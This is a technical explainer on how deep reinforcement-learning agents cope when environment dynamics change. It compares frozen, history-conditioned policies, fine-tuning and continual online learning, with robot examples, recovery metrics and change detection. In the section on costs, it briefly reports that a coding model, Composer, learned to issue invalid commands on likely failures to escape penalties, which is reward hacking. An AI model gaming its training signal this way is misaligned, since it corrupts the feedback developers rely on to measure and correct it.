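# Frozen policies, fine-tuning and continual online learning for deep reinforcement-learning agents when the dynamics change

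## The problem and the three strategies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and learns to repeat high-scoring behavior more often. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent stores what it has learned in the weights of a neural network, which are adjustable numbers. Engineers have used the method to beat a world champion at Go, steer stratospheric balloons and control tokamaks, the ring-shaped machines used in fusion research. In each project, they stopped the agent's learning before putting it to use. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this pattern "train-then-fix".

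An agent that is frozen after training has trouble when its environment starts to respond differently than it did during training. This can happen when a robot picks up a load, a joint wears, or the users of a service change their habits. The operators can then leave the agent as it is, retrain it on new data and freeze it again, or let it keep learning for as long as it operates. The best choice depends on how quickly each option restores performance, what resources it requires, and how long the new conditions will last, which the operators often cannot know in advance.

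### The basic terms, on one robot

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) trained a controller for the A1, a four-legged Unitree robot that weighs about 12 kilograms. A hundred times a second, the controller receives the state, s, which consists of 30 numbers: the angle and speed of each of 12 joints, the tilt of the body in two directions, and whether each of the four feet touches the ground. It outputs an action, a, of 12 target joint angles, which a simpler control loop turns into motor torques.

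Each step also yields a reward, r, a single number that scores the agent's performance on the task. For the A1, it is a weighted sum of ten terms. Forward speed earns points up to 0.35 meters per second, and the other terms subtract points for faults such as sideways drift, hard footfalls, jerky torques and slipping feet. The simulated robot learned to stand still when the full penalties applied from the start, so Kumar and colleagues began with very small penalties and raised them gradually.

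An episode is one attempt at the task. For the A1 it lasts at most 1,000 steps and ends early if the body sinks below 28 centimeters or tips too far. The return is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that an agent with γ = 1 − 1/T looks ahead on the order of T steps. At ten steps a second, a γ of 0.95 therefore corresponds to about two seconds.

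The policy maps states to actions, and training searches for weights that give the policy a high expected return. The dynamics, written P(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each next state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. For a walking robot, they depend on gravity, friction, mass and motor strength. The agent normally has no access to P and observes only the states that follow its actions.

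### What counts as a dynamics shift

Suppose someone straps five kilograms to the robot's back. The same 30 numbers and the same 12 target angles now lead to a different posture a hundredth of a second later. The task has not changed, and neither has the reward. Formally, a dynamics shift means that

P_train(s′ | s, a) ≠ P_test(s′ | s, a) for some s and a,

while the possible states and actions, the reward function, the discount factor and the distribution of starting states stay the same. *Target-Aligned Fusion for Decision-Sequence Learning under Dynamics Shift* (2025) uses this definition. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-TTT*, also hold fixed the way in which states produce observations, such as camera images.

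Under this definition, the dynamics shift if they differ for some s and a, but a difference confined to situations that never arise has no practical effect. Movement in the environment is not by itself a shift. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of obstacles that move one cell at every step under a fixed rule. The scene changes from step to step, but the dynamics are constant. If the obstacles start to move at random, or two cells at a time, the dynamics have shifted because the rule has changed.

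Whether a change counts as a change of state or of dynamics depends partly on what we include in the state. The A1's 30 numbers include neither the load nor the friction of the floor. If the load were a thirty-first number, adding weight would change the robot's state but not its dynamics. A common formulation has a hidden parameter ω determine the dynamics. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), this parameter varies over time, for example along a noisy sine wave, and the agent never observes it directly. The parameter does affect what the agent observes, so a memory of recent steps can help.

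Shifts also differ in timing. *STORI* (2025) distinguishes sudden drift, gradual drift, and recurring drift, in which earlier dynamics return. *Tracking Drift* (2026) creates such changes in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. For a sudden shift, it multiplies body mass by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3 and joint friction by one between 0.5 and 1.5. For a gradual shift, the factors change gradually within the same bounds, and for a periodic shift they follow a sine curve. Timing affects which remedy is suitable. According to *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a complete record of past experience may be adequate for tracking a slowly changing reward but harmful after a sudden change in what each action does. When old dynamics return, an agent that has kept its earlier skill can reuse it immediately.

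A change of appearance, such as new lighting or a moved camera, alters the observation that a given state produces but not how the legs respond to commands. Some changes affect both observations and dynamics. *RobustRLlib* (2026) treats camera, lighting and color changes as acting mainly on observations, but notes that moving an object may also alter the dynamics and the task feedback. A change of reward alters which actions are worth taking. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) describes a robot that earns ten points for touching a certain object. If touching that object later brings a punishment, the same observation requires a different action. A dynamics shift can also change which action an observation requires, even though the goal is the same.

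Distinguishing the kinds of shift matters because an agent's tolerance of one is a poor guide to its tolerance of another. Wibowo and colleagues reanalyze published results for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Random noise on its observations cut the return by 84%, while noise with the same standard deviation on its actions cut it by 34%. They count action noise as a change in dynamics because it alters what follows from a chosen action. The figures do not rank the two kinds of shift, because equal noise may not be an equally severe disturbance. Outside a laboratory, operators may not know which kind they face, because they see only a falling score.

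### The three strategies

All three definitions turn on what happens to the weights after the original training.

- With a **frozen policy**, the weights never change again, although the policy may carry a memory of recent observations.
- **Fine-tuning** is a bounded round of further training on data from the changed environment, after which the weights are fixed once more.
- In **continual online learning**, weight updates go on throughout use, with no planned end.

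Real systems can be hard to classify under these definitions, and the A1 is the first example. Its controller has a second network alongside the walking policy. This network takes the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second, and estimates eight numbers that summarize how load, friction and motor strength should affect the gait. The walking policy takes these numbers as an extra input. The robot adjusts to a new floor in less than a second without any change to its network weights, so its policy is frozen. This kind of frozen policy is called a history-conditioned policy.

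Wibowo and colleagues draw the line elsewhere, counting any use of experience gathered after the shift as adaptation, with or without weight updates. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) treat every agent as if it were searching through a set of simpler behaviors, its "basis", and define a continual learner as one that never settles on a single member. Whether an agent qualifies therefore depends on the basis chosen. The A1 settled before it left the simulator if the basis consists of all possible weight settings for its two networks. But if the basis consists of all memoryless rules from current state to action, the same robot switches rules whenever the ground changes and may never settle. Both choices are valid, but weights are the more useful dividing line for an operator, because new weights need fresh testing and can destroy old skills,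 whereas the robot's memory keeps its contents for only half a second.

Frequent retraining is harder to classify. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a model that suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. The company releases a version, records which suggestions users accept or reject, trains on that data and releases the next version. Rollout and data collection take 1.5 to 2 hours, during which, at that rate, a fixed set of weights answers roughly 30 million requests. Each round resembles fine-tuning, but the rounds repeat with no planned end, so the system as a whole is a continual online learner that updates in coarse steps. The same is true of the company's coding agent, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report a cycle of about five hours, with tests before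 each release.

An operator who orders a retraining whenever performance falls below some limit is doing repeated fine-tuning rather than continual online learning. Performance over time follows a sawtooth, falling until each retraining restores it. Behdin and colleagues would draw the boundary differently, by whether the agent itself or people outside it decide when and how to update. By that test Cursor's release cycle is a doubtful case, although they present it as a success for continual learning. Performance depends more on the length of the cycle relative to the speed of the change. A two-hour cycle is short if programmers' habits change over months, but too long to help a robot that has just stepped onto oil.

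The third awkward case has no policy network. Zhang and colleagues use a world model, a learned predictor of what follows an action. A planner tests 256 candidate action sequences in the predictor, a separate reward model scores the predicted outcomes, and the planner refines the best candidates over six rounds. The agent carries out the first five actions and plans again. After a shift, only the predictor's weights change, by at most one small update per round of planning, while the image encoder and the reward model stay fixed. If "policy" means the whole procedure from observation to action, the policy is changing, and this is online learning for as long as the updates run. If the updates stopped after 500 episodes and the result were kept, it would be fine-tuning.

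Because the reward model is fixed, the agent needs no reward signal in use, but the method cannot cope if the appearance or the goal changes at the same time as the dynamics. A related method, AdaJEPA, also updates the predictor but restores the original weights at the start of every episode. This still technically meets the definition of online learning, even though nothing learned carries over to the next episode.

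### Measures of recovery

The immediate drop is the change in performance when the dynamics shift, before the agent learns from new experience. Recovery time is the amount of interaction the agent needs to regain a stated performance level, measured in steps, episodes or minutes. The final level is performance at the end of the observation period. The area under the performance curve, divided by the length of the period, is the average performance over that period.

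Cumulative loss is the sum over episodes of the gap between the best achievable return and the actual return. If the best return is a constant J*, the loss over H episodes equals H × J* minus the area under the curve, so the two measures carry the same information. When the best policy keeps changing, theorists use a version of this loss called dynamic regret.

Each measure can mislead on its own. Wibowo and colleagues trained three standard learning algorithms in a grid world where the obstacles began moving after episode 250 of 400. The success rate of one algorithm, DQN, dropped by only 0.008 immediately after the change, but later sank to 0.66 before climbing to 0.91. The immediate drop was bound to be small because each point on their curves averages the preceding 50 episodes, so a single new episode can shift it by at most 0.02.

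Another algorithm, PPO, had a shorter average recovery time than DQN, 84 episodes against 91, yet it finished with a success rate of only 0.40. This happened because the scoring rule counts a run that never falls below its own earlier average as zero episodes, and a run that never reaches the target as the full 150. The average therefore mixes runs that had nothing to recover from with runs that failed to recover.

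The timing of measurements also matters. Zhang and colleagues tested their agent every 50 episodes on the same 100 separate episodes. It averaged 0.571 over the period on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.267 for the frozen version. Such tests measure how well the agent would perform if it went into use at that point. They omit whatever it loses during the learning episodes themselves, which may be most of the total loss for a physical robot. Zhang and colleagues also report a best score, the highest average at any checkpoint, but an operator could not identify that checkpoint without running the same tests.

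### What each strategy costs

Besides losing reward, an agent that learns from new interaction needs time and can do damage. Kumar and colleagues note that an earlier method needed four to eight minutes of walking data to adapt to a new setting. They doubt that collecting even three to five minutes of data would be feasible on rocky ground, because a robot without a suitable gait falls and may break. In this case, the burden of collecting data is hard to separate from the harm caused by failures during learning.

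A frozen policy needs most of its computing before deployment, while online learning needs computing for as long as the system runs. The A1's frozen walking policy, for example, took about 24 hours to train on a desktop machine with one graphics processor, and its memory network took another three.

Someone also has to measure the reward, which a simulator supplies automatically. Behdin and colleagues contrast a robot vacuum cleaner in the factory, where instruments can score everything it does, with one in a home, where feedback is sporadic. A faulty measurement can be worse than none. Composer's developers at first discarded training examples in which the model had issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those examples were then discarded without a penalty. Jackson and colleagues corrected this by counting such commands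 as failures.

That repair took staff time, as do monitoring, testing new versions and keeping a fallback policy ready. Finally, later updates can make an agent lose earlier skills, which is called forgetting. Measurements taken only under the new dynamics cannot detect it. Zhang and colleagues state that they did not test whether their agent could still handle the original dynamics.

### A worked example

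Some invented figures show how these quantities interact. Suppose the best possible return after a shift is 100 per episode.

- The frozen policy earns 70, a loss of 30 per episode for as long as the new dynamics last.
- Under fine-tuning, the old policy stays in use for 100 episodes while the operators collect data, again at a loss of 30. After the update the loss is 5.
- The online learner does worse at first, because it is experimenting and has little data. It loses 40 per episode for 20 episodes. The loss then falls in a straight line to 8 at episode 100 and stays there.

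The online learner's loss totals 800 over the first 20 episodes. It averages 24 per episode over the next 80, which adds 1,920 and brings the total to 2,720 by episode 100. Each later episode adds 8.

| Episodes since the shift | Frozen | Fine-tuning | Online learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,500 | 1,500 (update not yet begun) | 1,820 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,720 |
| 150 | 4,500 | 3,250 | 3,120 |
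| 500 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 5,920 |

If the new dynamics last only 50 episodes, keeping the frozen policy is the best choice. The online learner's total loss falls below the frozen policy's at about episode 85 and remains the lowest until about episode 193. After that, fine-tuning has the lowest total because its steady loss is 5, compared with 8 for the online learner.

Recovery time can give a different ranking. With a target return of 90, the online learner recovers at episode 95 and the fine-tuned policy at episode 100. If the target is raised to 94, the online learner never recovers.

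The calculation so far counts only lost reward. Let F be the other resources that a round of fine-tuning uses, such as staff time, computing and tests, measured in the same units. Each episode after the update loses 30 − 5 = 25 less than it would under the frozen policy, so the savings match F after F/25 episodes. If F = 1,000, that takes 40 episodes, so the new dynamics must last at least 140 episodes, including the 100 before the update.

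The fixed cost F matters far more in the comparison with online learning, because fine-tuning saves only 3 per episode. At episode 100, fine-tuning is already 280 behind before counting F, so it needs (280 + F)/3 more episodes to catch up. With F = 1,000, it catches up at about episode 527, instead of 193 with no fixed cost. These figures assume that online learning costs nothing to run. If monitoring and computing cost the online learner 2 per episode from the start, fine-tuning with the same F catches up at episode 316.

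## How each strategy works

The three strategies get information about new dynamics at different times. A frozen policy gets most of it before deployment, from a simulator that covers many possible dynamics, and sometimes a little more during use, from a memory of recent steps. Fine-tuning uses a batch of data that operators collect after the shift, and continual online learning uses every new step. The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) sorts methods by where they keep learned information: in the network's context, in an external store, or in the network's parameters, which is the only option that involves new weights.

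### Training across many dynamics

Domain randomization is the simplest way to prepare a frozen policy. Engineers choose a set of physical parameters ξ, such as mass and friction, and a distribution p(ξ) over their values. Training then searches for policy weights θ that maximize the average return over that distribution:

max_θ E_{ξ∼p(ξ)} [ J(π_θ, ξ) ],

where J(π_θ, ξ) is the expected return of the policy π_θ in a simulator with parameters ξ.

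*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) used this objective to train a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. The training randomized 95 parameters, including the mass of each arm link, the friction of the puck and the height of the table. The simulator drew new values at the start of each episode and held most of them constant throughout, but it redrew the sensor noise and the time between actions at every step. The policy then ran on a real arm without further training.

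Engineers usually set the randomization ranges by hand. Automatic domain randomization instead widens each range whenever the policy reaches a set performance threshold within it. *Physical AI* (2026) describes this method as a curriculum. OpenAI used it in 2019 to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube.

Randomizing a simulator's parameters cannot reproduce an effect that its equations leave out, such as a kind of friction inside the gears. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing the parameters is equivalent to adding extra torque at the robot's joints, and that the simulator's equations limit which extra torques are possible. The paper's remedy is to add disturbing torques from a small neural network, which computes them from the robot's state. The network is never trained, but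 gets new random weights at the start of each episode, which produces a greater variety of disturbances than changing the simulator's parameters can.

### Why a wide range can make a policy conservative

Suppose a robot without memory has two gaits. The fast gait earns 100 points on a dry floor and 0 on ice, where the robot falls. The slow gait earns 60 on both. If a share q of the training episodes are on ice, the fast gait averages 100 × (1 − q) points and the slow gait 60, so training favors the slow gait once q exceeds 0.4. The robot then gives up 40 points per episode on dry floors, even if it never walks on ice after training. At q = 0.5, a robot that could recognize the floor would average 80 points instead of 60.

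*Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that made this kind of compromise. Dai and colleagues trained a two-legged robot in simulation with payloads of up to 20 kilograms and friction coefficients from 0.05 to 1.5, then tested it in a second simulator with a payload of 15 kilograms. The load was well within the training range, but the robot sank into a deep crouch and walked on its knees. Its success rate was 0% because the test required upright walking, not because the robot fell. A policy trained with payloads of up to 3 kilograms did fall, and succeeded in only about 3% of the test segments.

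A narrow range can therefore be as bad as a wide one. Cha and colleagues compared three widths on a humanoid robot 1.8 meters tall. The robot's forward speed typically differed from the commanded speed by 0.35 meters per second with the narrow ranges, 0.27 with the wide ones and 0.20 with the intermediate ones. The intermediate ranges did best partly because the researchers had tuned them for this robot, and engineers working on another robot would have to repeat the tuning.

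*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important dynamics first and randomizing only what remains uncertain. It also warns against implausible combinations of parameters, because training a policy to handle robots that could not exist reduces its performance. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), caution helps when the target is unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise reduces performance unnecessarily.

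### Training for the worst case

Robust training replaces the average with a minimum:

max_θ min_{P∈U} J(π_θ, P).

Here U, the uncertainty set, contains all the dynamics the engineers want to guard against. In the example of the two gaits, the worst return is 0 for the fast gait and 60 for the slow one. The slow gait is the better choice even if only one floor in a thousand is icy, because the worst return depends on whether U includes ice, not on how often ice occurs.

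*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) defines U by distance from the training simulator. For each state and action, the distribution of next states may differ from the simulator's by at most ε in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. A larger ε protects against bigger shifts but reduces performance more under the original dynamics. In the paper's analysis, the gap between a policy's value under the original dynamics and its value in the worst case grows at most in proportion to √ε.

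For a walking robot, U is too large to search completely, so practical methods approximate the minimum. EPOpt, an early method, samples many parameter settings and trains on the fraction with the lowest returns. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) instead trains a second network, the adversary, to push the simulated robot off balance. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's. The policy trains for some rounds while the adversary's weights stay fixed, and then the roles reverse.

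The limit on the adversary's force plays the same role as ε. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training, while setting it too high can let the adversary stop the robot from ever accomplishing its task. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) describes later findings that training the robot and adversary in turns can be unstable and fail to converge even in simple linear control problems.

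Kim and Sreenath's own method, RAPO, avoids a direct search for the worst case. It keeps a collection of simulators with different parameters and samples simulator k with a probability proportional to

ρ_k × exp(−β h_k),

where ρ_k is the simulator's original share and h_k is an estimate of the policy's value there. With β = 0, this is plain domain randomization, and as β grows it approaches worst-case training. If two simulators start with equal shares and have values of 10 and 8, then β = 1 gives the harder one about 88% of the samples. A second network applies a similar weighting within episodes, to possible next states.

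Kim and Sreenath compared these methods on a simulated drone that carries a load on a cable. Training covered loads of up to 0.25 kilograms and cables of up to half a meter. The test outside that range used a 0.5-kilogram load and a one-meter cable, with random disturbances up to twice as strong.

| Training method | Tracking error inside the range (cm) | Tracking error outside it (cm) | Crashes outside it |
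|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the original dynamics | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomization | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| EPOpt (lowest returns) | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| RARL (adversary) | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| RAPO (reweighted simulators) | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

The tracking errors exclude episodes that ended in a crash, so they understate the problems of methods that crash often. Caution reduces accuracy most clearly in EPOpt, whose error inside the training range is 1.6 centimeters larger than plain PPO's. Its crash rate is hard to distinguish from that of domain randomization, because a difference of four percentage points in 20 test episodes is less than one crash. RAPO performed best outside the range and lost almost no performance inside it, but it needs more computation per training step than PPO.

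### Policies that infer the dynamics

A history-conditioned policy is meant to let a robot tell ice from a dry floor and adapt its gait to each. Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), the method behind the A1 controller of Kumar and colleagues, trains such a policy in two stages before deployment.

1. **Training with privileged information.** The simulator supplies a vector e of 17 numbers that a real robot could not easily measure: the load and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the local height of the ground. An encoder μ compresses them into the eight numbers z = μ(e). The walking policy computes its next action from the state, its previous action and z, so that a_t = π(x_t, a_{t−1}, z_t). Reinforcement learning trains the policy and the encoder together.
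2. **Learning to do without it.** The robot's memory network, φ, learns to estimate z from recent steps. Because the simulator can compute the correct z, this is ordinary supervised learning that minimizes ‖φ(history) − μ(e)‖². The simulated robot walks on φ's own estimates during this stage. They are poor at first, so the training data include the stumbles that follow a wrong estimate. If the robot walked with the correct z, φ would see only good walking.
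3. **Deployment.** With its weights fixed, φ updates its estimate about ten times a second, and the faster walking policy uses the latest one. Kumar and colleagues also tried a single network that read the whole history directly. It could run only ten times a second on the robot's computer and learned unnatural gaits in simulation.

The method works because a joint responds differently to the same command on ice, on concrete or under a load. The estimator does not need to identify the cause of the difference. If a heavy load and weak motors have the same effect on the joints and require the same correction, z can represent both the same way.

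In simulation, Kumar and colleagues tested the policy on parameter ranges slightly wider than those in training and redrew the parameters with a probability of 1% at each step, or about once a second. RMA succeeded in 73.5% of episodes, close to the 76.2% of a policy that received the true z. A randomized policy without memory succeeded in 62.4%, and a version that estimated the physical parameters instead of z succeeded in 56.5%. A method that optimized z on recorded walking data succeeded in 41.7% because it was too slow to keep up with the changes.

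The 2021 trials on the physical A1 drew attention because the policy had trained only in simulation. The robot crossed sand, mud and hiking trails without a failure, walked down outdoor stairs in 70% of trials and crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90%. It could carry 12 kilograms, its own weight, although the maximum load in training was 6 kilograms. The indoor percentages are rough because they come from about five trials per setup.

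Before RMA, Peng and colleagues used memory in this way for a puck-pushing policy. Their policy had a recurrent network, which carries a summary of past steps forward and learns what to put in it. They gave the true physical parameters only to the value network, which estimates future reward during training and is not used in deployment.

#### Longer memories

Half a second of memory is enough to notice a slip but too short for working out how to walk on three legs. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, extended the memory to many seconds and let it survive a fall. Their training objective adds up the return over several attempts with the same robot:

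max_θ E [ G₁ + G₂ + … + G_k ],

where G_i is the return of attempt i, with later rewards discounted, and the memory carries over from one attempt to the next. Under this objective, a clumsy first attempt can pay off if it reveals something that improves the later ones.

LocoFormer's policy trained on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. It uses a transformer, a type of network that can draw on any earlier observation in its memory. The transformer divides the past into segments of 128 steps, and each of its six layers can reach one segment further back. Its memory can therefore span at most 7 × 128 = 896 steps, or about 18 seconds at 50 steps a second.

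Liu and colleagues tested the policy in simulation on ten robot models absent from its training. On a scale from 0 to 1 for progress toward a goal, it scored 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, while specialist policies trained for each robot averaged 0.99. A recurrent network with the same training reached only 0.37, so lengthening the training attempts is not enough if the network cannot use them. A transformer that received a description of the robot's body but had a memory of just 64 steps scored 0.78.

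On physical robots, the policy adapted to damage it had not encountered in training. When the experimenters locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forward, then shifted its weight and walked on the other three legs after two or three seconds. A robot with its lower legs cut off stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before moving forward with large swings of the thighs. Another robot, balancing on two legs without ankle motors, fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third. These are single demonstrations without success rates, so they don't show how often such recoveries happen.

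Training the policy took about 500 times as much computing as training a specialist policy, though far less per robot when the policy serves many designs. Engineers also had to write the program that generates the robots, which may be harder for tasks other than walking. The length of the memory also limits what the policy can adapt to. A locked knee affects every step, so the memory always contains recent evidence of it, but if the robot meets a patch of ice once an hour, each encounter will have left the memory long before the next.

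Researchers have since applied the idea to robot arms. *RopeFormer* (2026) uses the same kind of transformer memory to handle ropes. *RoboTTT* (2026) extends the context to 8,000 steps, about five minutes at 30 steps a second. An ordinary transformer responds more slowly as its memory fills, so RoboTTT uses layers that compress the past into a small set of weights, which change during use. This makes it harder to call the policy frozen, although those weights serve as a memory and the rest of the network stays fixed.

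A long history can also cause problems in training, because a robot's successive actions tend to be similar and a network can achieve a low training error by copying its last action. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) warns that such a policy does not use the information in its memory and fails when the next action should differ from the last.

### Fine-tuning on data from the changed environment

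The methods so far prepare the policy before anyone knows what will change. Fine-tuning starts afterwards, and there are four main ways to do it.

#### Continuing an off-policy algorithm

An off-policy algorithm can learn from actions that a different policy chose, including old recordings. A common type estimates Q(s, a), the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. For each recorded step, the algorithm computes the target

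y = r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′)

and moves Q(s, a) toward it. The policy then chooses the action with the highest Q.

*Never Stop Learning* (Julian, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple way to fine-tune a grasping robot's policy. The old policy collects attempts under the new conditions, and training resumes from the old weights at a quarter of the original learning rate, using equal parts old and new data. The robot need not run during training, and its operators install the new weights at the end.

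The old data keep the network from overfitting to a few hundred new attempts and help preserve earlier skills. After the dynamics change, however, they also include outcomes that no longer occur. If an action's value was 100 and is now 0, sampling old and new data equally pulls the estimate toward 50, unless the network's input shows which dynamics apply. A visible change, such as a different gripper in the camera's view, is therefore easier to learn from mixed data than a hidden one, such as a worn gear.

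#### Continuing an on-policy algorithm

On-policy algorithms such as PPO learn only from recent actions of the current policy. After each batch of experience, PPO computes the advantage A of each action, which is how much better it turned out than expected, and makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. It also limits the size of each change. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, PPO maximizes the average of

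min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) × A ),

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two bounds. With the common choice c = 0.2, raising the probability of a good action from 10% to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further in the same round brings no additional gain.

PPO's cautious updates suit fine-tuning because they keep the new policy close to one that already works. But PPO discards each batch of data after a few updates, so it needs many of them. The walking policy in RMA needed 1.2 billion simulated steps, which would take a single robot acting 100 times a second 139 days to collect. Fine-tuning requires far fewer steps, but engineers still often run PPO in a simulator or a learned model instead of on the physical machine because of the amount of data it needs.

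#### Correcting the simulator

System identification uses data from the changed robot to find the physical parameters that best explain its motion:

ξ* = argmin_ξ Σ_t ‖ s_{t+1} − f_ξ(s_t, a_t) ‖²,

where f_ξ is the simulator with parameters ξ. Engineers then retrain the policy in the simulator with ξ*. The robot only has to supply recorded states and actions, because the simulator can compute the reward.

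A simulator with a wrong parameter value can be worse than no simulator. In their comparison, Dai and colleagues fitted the added mass and floor friction to recorded motion, then retrained the policy with the fitted values. The retrained policy succeeded in 96% of test segments with the heavy payload but in none on the slippery floor. The fit gave a friction coefficient of 0.89, but the true value was 0.25, so the policy was retrained for a floor with much better grip. RMA, which never estimates friction explicitly, succeeded in about 95% of segments on the same floor.

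Fitting a distribution instead of a single value reduces this risk. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* reviews SimOpt and BayRn, which both do this by adjusting the randomization ranges. SimOpt adjusts them until simulated motion matches real motion, while BayRn uses the returns that the resulting policies earn on the real robot, so it requires a measured reward.

*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies domain randomization when the real data are a fixed dataset. According to the paper, the known upper bound on the loss under uniform randomization grows roughly as N³ log N, where N is the number of candidate simulators. Ten times as many candidates therefore make the bound over a thousand times larger. The actual loss may grow much more slowly, but the result gives a reason to rule out implausible simulators before training.

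#### Adapting a world model and retraining inside it

A world model can represent changes that have no matching parameter in the simulator, because it learns the robot's responses directly from data. Dai and colleagues pretrain a policy and a world model together in simulation, collect about 30 minutes of data from the changed robot, and continue training the model on those data. They then hold the model's weights fixed and run PPO on the episodes it predicts. They later try the resulting policy on a physical two-legged robot.

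The main danger is that PPO will find actions that succeed only because the model is wrong. In one test, a model trained on data from a single policy predicted that a second policy would walk steadily, but the second policy collapsed immediately in the simulator. Dai and colleagues therefore collect data with 20 different policies. They also make several predictions of each next state and subtract a penalty from the reward when the predictions disagree, which discourages the policy from entering situations where the model's predictions are unreliable.

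Prediction errors also accumulate over each imagined episode, so the episodes have to be short. On the simulated slippery floor, policies trained on two-second imagined episodes succeeded in 93.6% of trials, compared with 12.6% for policies trained on 20-second episodes.

### Updating the weights during use

A continual online learner applies similar rules to a live stream of experience. Many such learners maintain an estimate V(s) of the future reward from each state. After every step they compute the temporal-difference error,

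δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

which compares the earlier prediction with the reward just received plus the prediction for the next state. They then make two updates:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ,
θ ← θ + α_θ δ ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s).

The first update corrects the prediction, and the second makes the action more likely if δ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a robot predicts a value of 50, receives a reward of 1 and arrives in a state worth 40. With γ = 0.95, δ is 1 + 38 − 50 = −11. A step size α of 0.1 lowers the estimate to 48.9, and the robot becomes slightly less likely to repeat the action. A neural network computes V for all states with shared weights, so an update for one state also changes the predictions for others. Online learning can therefore damage skills that the agent is not currently using.

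#### Step size and replay

The step size α determines how quickly old experience fades. In the simplest case, where the learner tracks a single average, a fraction (1 − α)^n of the original error remains after n updates. The error halves in about seven updates with α = 0.1 and in about 69 with α = 0.01. The larger step size also leaves more error from random variation in the data, typically 23% of the noise in a single observation, compared with 7% for α = 0.01. No constant step size is best both just after a shift and during a long stable period.

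Many learning algorithms shrink the step size over time, which works well as long as the dynamics stay the same. A learner with step size α = 1/n, where n is the number of observations so far, averages all of them equally. After 10,000 observations of the old dynamics, it would need 10,000 of the new ones to move its estimate halfway to the correct value.

Replay creates a similar delay. An off-policy learner usually stores past steps in a buffer and reuses each one many times, so it needs less interaction with the environment and its updates are more stable. If the buffer holds the last 100,000 steps, 90% of its examples still describe the old dynamics 10,000 steps after a sudden shift. A smaller buffer, or one that favors recent steps, lets the learner adapt sooner but makes updates somewhat less stable. If earlier dynamics return, the old examples become useful again.

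#### Learning without a reward

Temporal-difference updates need rewards, at least occasionally. A world model can be updated without rewards because each new observation shows what its last prediction should have been. The update reduces the error ‖ŝ_{t+1} − s_{t+1}‖², where ŝ_{t+1} is the predicted next state, and a planner then uses the updated model to choose actions. The planner still needs a way to score predicted outcomes, such as the fixed reward model of Zhang and colleagues.

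In either case, the data must contain the relevant information. A robot that always walks slowly learns little about how its new load affects running. Online learners therefore add some random variation to their actions, which slightly lowers performance and adds risk on a physical machine.

#### Detecting a change

Constant updating is unnecessary if the dynamics rarely change. Another option is to monitor the system and respond only when something appears to have shifted. A classic detector is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". At each step it takes a number x_t, such as the prediction error of a world model, and updates a running total:

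S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − m − k).

Here m is the normal average of x_t, and k is an allowance for small deviations. The detector raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold h.

Suppose the error normally averages 1.0 and k is 0.5. Before a shift, the total tends to fall by 0.5 per step, so it stays near zero. If the average error rises to 2.0, the total climbs by about 0.5 per step and reaches a threshold of 5 after about ten steps. Doubling the threshold to 10 doubles the delay to about 20 steps, but a false alarm then requires a much longer run of errors that are high by chance.

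*Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (2023) applies the general theory of this trade-off to reinforcement learning. If T is the required average time between false alarms, the delay of a well-designed CUSUM detector is approximately

ln(T) / I,

where I measures how much evidence of the change each step provides. With I = 0.5, an average of 1,000 steps between false alarms implies a delay of about 14 steps, and an average of a million steps implies 28. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the delay. Even so, a robot that acts 100 times a second completes a million steps in less than three hours, so operators may need a stricter threshold still.

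The value of I depends on the policy. If a robot never brakes hard, its movements will contain little evidence that the floor has become slippery. Detecting changes may therefore be slow under the policy that earns the highest reward, and the paper defines a separate "best" policy for detection.

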